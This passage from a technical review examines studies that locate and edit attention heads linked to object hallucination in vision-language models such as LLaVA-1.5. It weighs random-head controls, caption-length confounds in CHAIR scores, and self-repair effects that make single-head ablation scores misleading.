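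Researchers also need to compare the effect of removing the located heads with that of removing others, because almost any large edit could change what a model writes. The control should edit the same number of heads, in the same layers and in the same way. Matching the layers rules out depth as the explanation. Several random sets are better than one, since a single set might contain unusually important heads.

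Caption length matters because a model can improve its CHAIR scores by writing less. If a caption mentions n objects and each has an independent chance p of being false, then

CHAIRs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, CHAIRs falls from 41% with five mentions to 27% with three, although the model is no more accurate. CHAIRi stays at 10% in this example, but in real captions it falls too. A fair test therefore reports caption length and recall (the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions).

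### Fine-tuning hallucination heads and random heads

Yang and colleagues trained the 30 heads with the highest contrastive influence scores for 200 steps on LLaVA's own instruction data. They changed only the heads' query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and the model's final output matrix. For comparison, they trained 30 random heads in one run and all the model's parameters in another.

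| Trained part | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.8% | 13.3% |
| All parameters | 56.3% | 15.6% |
| 30 random heads | 54.4% | 15.7% |
| 30 hallucination heads | 35.0% | 8.7% |

If each rate comes from 500 captions, as in the paper's main results, the difference between two CHAIRs values has a standard error of about 3 points. The small increases in the two comparison runs could therefore be due to chance, but the 19-point gap between removing random heads and removing hallucination heads is too large for that.

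Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that less than 3% of the heads are the main cause of hallucination. That depends on whether all the runs had the same training objective, which the paper doesn't specify. For the hallucination heads, it was

loss = Σ over tokens [ −log P(token) + 2 · Σ over heads log(text attention) ]

The left term trains the model to predict the next token, and the right term penalises text attention. As written, the penalty is strong. Halving the text attention of all 30 heads would lower the loss by 2 · 30 · ln 2, or about 42 per token, while the next-token term is typically around 1 for a fluent model.

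If the random heads trained without the penalty, the result may come from reducing text attention in only one of the runs rather than from the choice of heads. The formula also sums only over the hallucination heads, so using it unchanged in the random-head run would have penalised the attention of heads that the training couldn't directly alter. The comparison is fair in this respect only if the penalty applied to the random heads' own text attention.

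The run with all parameters is even harder to interpret, because it also changed the value matrices. When Yang and colleagues added the value matrices to the training of the hallucination heads, CHAIRi rose to 20.9%, above the original 13.3%. So how researchers change the heads can matter as much as which heads they choose.

Their earlier experiment doesn't depend on a training objective. It scaled down text attention by the same factor in the hallucination heads and in random heads, and changing the random heads again had much less effect. But they don't say whether the random heads in either experiment came from the same layers as the hallucination heads.

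They don't report caption length or recall either. Three people rated 500 captions per method from 1 to 5. For fluent and descriptive writing, the original model scored 3.99 and the fine-tuned model 4.01, so a drastic loss of detail is unlikely. The score fell slightly, to 3.85, with the method that switches off text attention above a threshold. In one printed example, this method removes the mention of a bench by leaving out the whole paragraph about the background, though the captions in three other examples are about as long as before. The same method lowered CHAIRs by 2.8 to 9.8 points in four larger models, but there was no comparison with random heads.

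### A control from the same layers

Sandhu and colleagues used a stricter control. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that could change only the queries, keys and values of the 32 heads they had selected by ablation. Each training example paired a human caption from COCO with a caption in which the model had named an absent object. Training raised the probability of the human caption relative to the model's caption.

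For the control, they trained the same kind of adapter on the same pairs, but for 32 other heads. They drew these at random, with the same number in each layer as in the selected set. These are the results on 200 images:

| Trained heads | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| 32 random heads | 40.0% | 13.1% |
| 32 selected heads | 10.0% | 5.4% |

The random-head adapter did no better than the unmodified model. Both adapters had the same size, layers and training data, so none of these can explain the difference between them. The main weakness is that there was only one random set of heads.

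Training the random heads had no effect at all, which is a little puzzling. The human captions were shorter than the model's, so training should have shortened the model's captions whichever heads it changed. Sandhu and colleagues don't report caption lengths for this test. If the random-head adapter still wrote long captions, it probably learned little from the pairs. The selected heads might then differ from the others mainly in how easily training can use them to shorten captions.

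The main test, on 400 images, also included a controller that acts while the model generates text. At each token, it averages the image attention of the 32 selected heads. If the average is below 0.08, it lowers the logits of all object words by 10 times the shortfall, so by at most 0.8.

| Method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 words |
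| Adapter | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 words |
| Controller | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 words |
| Adapter and controller | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 words |

The adapter reduced CHAIRs by 28% here, compared with 75% on the control images. Chance differences between the images probably don't explain this gap, because 26.5% and 10.0% are about five standard errors apart. The control images don't seem to have been easier either, since the random-head adapter's captions contained false objects at about the usual rate.

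The adapter may have named fewer objects on the control images. If every hallucinated caption contains one false object, dividing CHAIRs by CHAIRi gives the number of objects per caption, which is about 1.9 for the selected heads on the control images and 2.5 in the main test. But 1.9 objects per caption at the main test's CHAIRi of 10.4% would give a CHAIRs of about 19%, so something else must have differed. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the main test is a safer guide to the size of the effect.

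### Shorter captions and missing objects

The full method, with adapter and controller, halved caption length and lowered recall from 78% to 70%. Suppose the images contain 100 real objects and each object counts once. With a CHAIRi of 15.6%, the unmodified model names 78 real objects and about 14 false ones. With a CHAIRi of 9.6%, the edited model names 70 real objects and about 7 false ones, so it loses roughly one real object for every false one. Dropping mentions at random would lose about five real objects for every false one, so the edit removes false objects selectively. Ending captions earlier is also somewhat selective, though, because late mentions are less reliable.

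Sandhu and colleagues tested the role of length by giving both models the same token limits:

| Token limit | Model | Average length | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | unmodified | 49.5 words | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 64 | adapter and controller | 27.9 words | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| 80 | unmodified | 60.8 words | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 80 | adapter and controller | 29.6 words | 23.0% | 9.6% |
| 128 | unmodified | 84.2 words | 51.3% | 17.9% |
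| 128 | adapter and controller | 43.7 words | 21.5% | 9.2% |

The relative reduction in CHAIRs grew from 23% with a 64-token limit to 58% with a 128-token limit. Sandhu and colleagues argue that shorter output can't explain the entire reduction, but they acknowledge that output lengths still differ. At every limit, the edited model wrote about half as many words as the unedited model.

Comparing across token limits brings the caption lengths much closer. The edited model wrote 43.7 words with a limit of 128 tokens, and the unmodified model wrote 49.5 with a limit of 64. The gap in CHAIRs is then 6.5 points, about two standard errors, instead of 30, and the gap in CHAIRi is 1.5 points. This comparison is rough because the 64-token limit cuts off many of the unmodified model's captions. Still, it suggests that most of the reduction at 128 tokens comes with the shorter captions and that a modest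 part may remain at equal length.

The results for the edited model are also inconsistent with each other. If it always picked the most likely token, as the unmodified model did, a higher token limit could only add words to a caption, so neither CHAIRs nor the average length could fall. Yet CHAIRs fell from 23.0% to 21.5% between the limits of 80 and 128 tokens, and with the adapter alone, the average length fell from 28.4 to 27.6 words between 64 and 80 tokens. The runs must have differed in something besides the limit, perhaps the adapter or the decoding. A similar difference might explain the unusually large effect on the control images.

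Sandhu and colleagues also tested SPIN, a method that suppresses heads with low image attention at each token. It changed CHAIRs by about +2, 0 and −4 points at the three limits, so choosing heads by their image attention alone did little to reduce hallucination here.

### Why the scores of single heads don't add up

Researchers usually choose heads by ablating them one at a time but then edit them in groups, and a group's effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of its heads' individual effects. Suppose head A adds 0.5 to the logit of "bench" and head B adds 0.1, but B adds another 0.4 when A is removed. Removing either head alone lowers the logit by 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 0.6. In another pair, head C adds 0.5, and head D adds 0.3 only because it depends on C's output. Removing C alone lowers the logit by 0.8 and removing D alone lowers it by 0.3, but removing both lowers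 it by 0.8, less than the 1.1 that their separate effects add up to.

Researchers have observed compensation like B's in text-only models, where they call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. A layer could therefore contribute a lot to the answer directly but seem unimportant when ablated.

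Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's contribution, and the correct word became more likely without the head.

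Some of the compensation comes from rescaling the running sum just before the output. Removing a head often shrinks the sum, so the model divides by a smaller factor and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head boosts the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 · 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. For one head in a small model, setting its output to zero could even raise the logit of a word that the head supported. LLaVA-1.5 is built on a Llama model, which uses a similar rescaling, so the zero-ablation scores of Yang and colleagues may include some of this effect.

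Resisting heads can also compensate for the loss of a driving head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the three name movers in GPT-2 small are ablated, the two heads that normally make the correct name less likely account for 39% of the self-repair. In a caption, a head that resists "bench" might similarly resist it less once a driving head is gone, which would make the driving head look weaker than it is.

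Ablating one head at a time can reveal little in LLaVA-1.5-7B, even when the model names an object correctly. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* describes an experiment in which the model named the main object in a photograph. The researchers blocked the image information reaching each head in turn by substituting average keys and values from other images. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

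The linear model they instead fitted to random ablations explained more than 77% of the variation in the logit on average. To check the resulting ranking, they started with every head ablated and restored heads in order of importance until the logit reached 80% of its normal value. They needed fewer heads than with a ranking based on single ablations. Starting with every head intact, they had to ablate many more heads to push the logit below 20%, which suggests that other heads can take over from the most important ones.

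If false objects involve similar redundancy, removing the 20 heads with the highest individual scores may prevent fewer hallucinations than removing some other set of 20. Nobody appears to have tried the method on hallucinated words. At 0.81 GPU hours per image, running it on the 1,500 images Yang and colleagues used would take about 1,200 GPU hours.

### Does a successful edit show that these are the right heads?

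Editing one part of a model can prevent an error by overriding a mistake made in another part. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name in the prompt, then put back the original outputs of different layers to measure which ones restored the correct answer. They then edited the MLP at one layer to make the model give a different answer.

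Hase and colleagues' edits achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer they tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the measure of where the fact was located raised this only to 94.8%. They conclude that finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding the best place to change its behaviour. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere would work as well.

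Random-head controls address that objection by applying the edit to randomly chosen heads, but the result can depend on the edit. Wang and Veitch located the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a calculated vector to each head's output improved the model's answers far more than the same procedure did with 16 random sets of heads. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set, random heads often worked as well as the located ones, and nearly as well as training the whole model. They then edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of them each worked just as well alone.

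Setting text attention to zero is also a simple, untrained edit, so Yang and colleagues' comparison of hallucination heads with random heads could mislead in the same way. Sandhu and colleagues come closer to answering the objection, because they trained both sets of heads and the random set still failed. However, they used the same training settings for both. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads needed higher learning rates, so a random set that fails with one learning rate might work with another.

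However, training can give a head a new function, so if a trained edit to random heads prevents hallucinations, that doesn't show that those heads helped produce them or that the located heads didn't. Ablation is a more direct test because it only removes what a head already does. In the studies of false premises and false counts, ablating the located heads changed the answers far more than ablating random ones. The corresponding test for free captions would be to ablate the located heads and several random sets from the same layers, then compare hallucination at equal caption length and recall. No published study appears to have done this.
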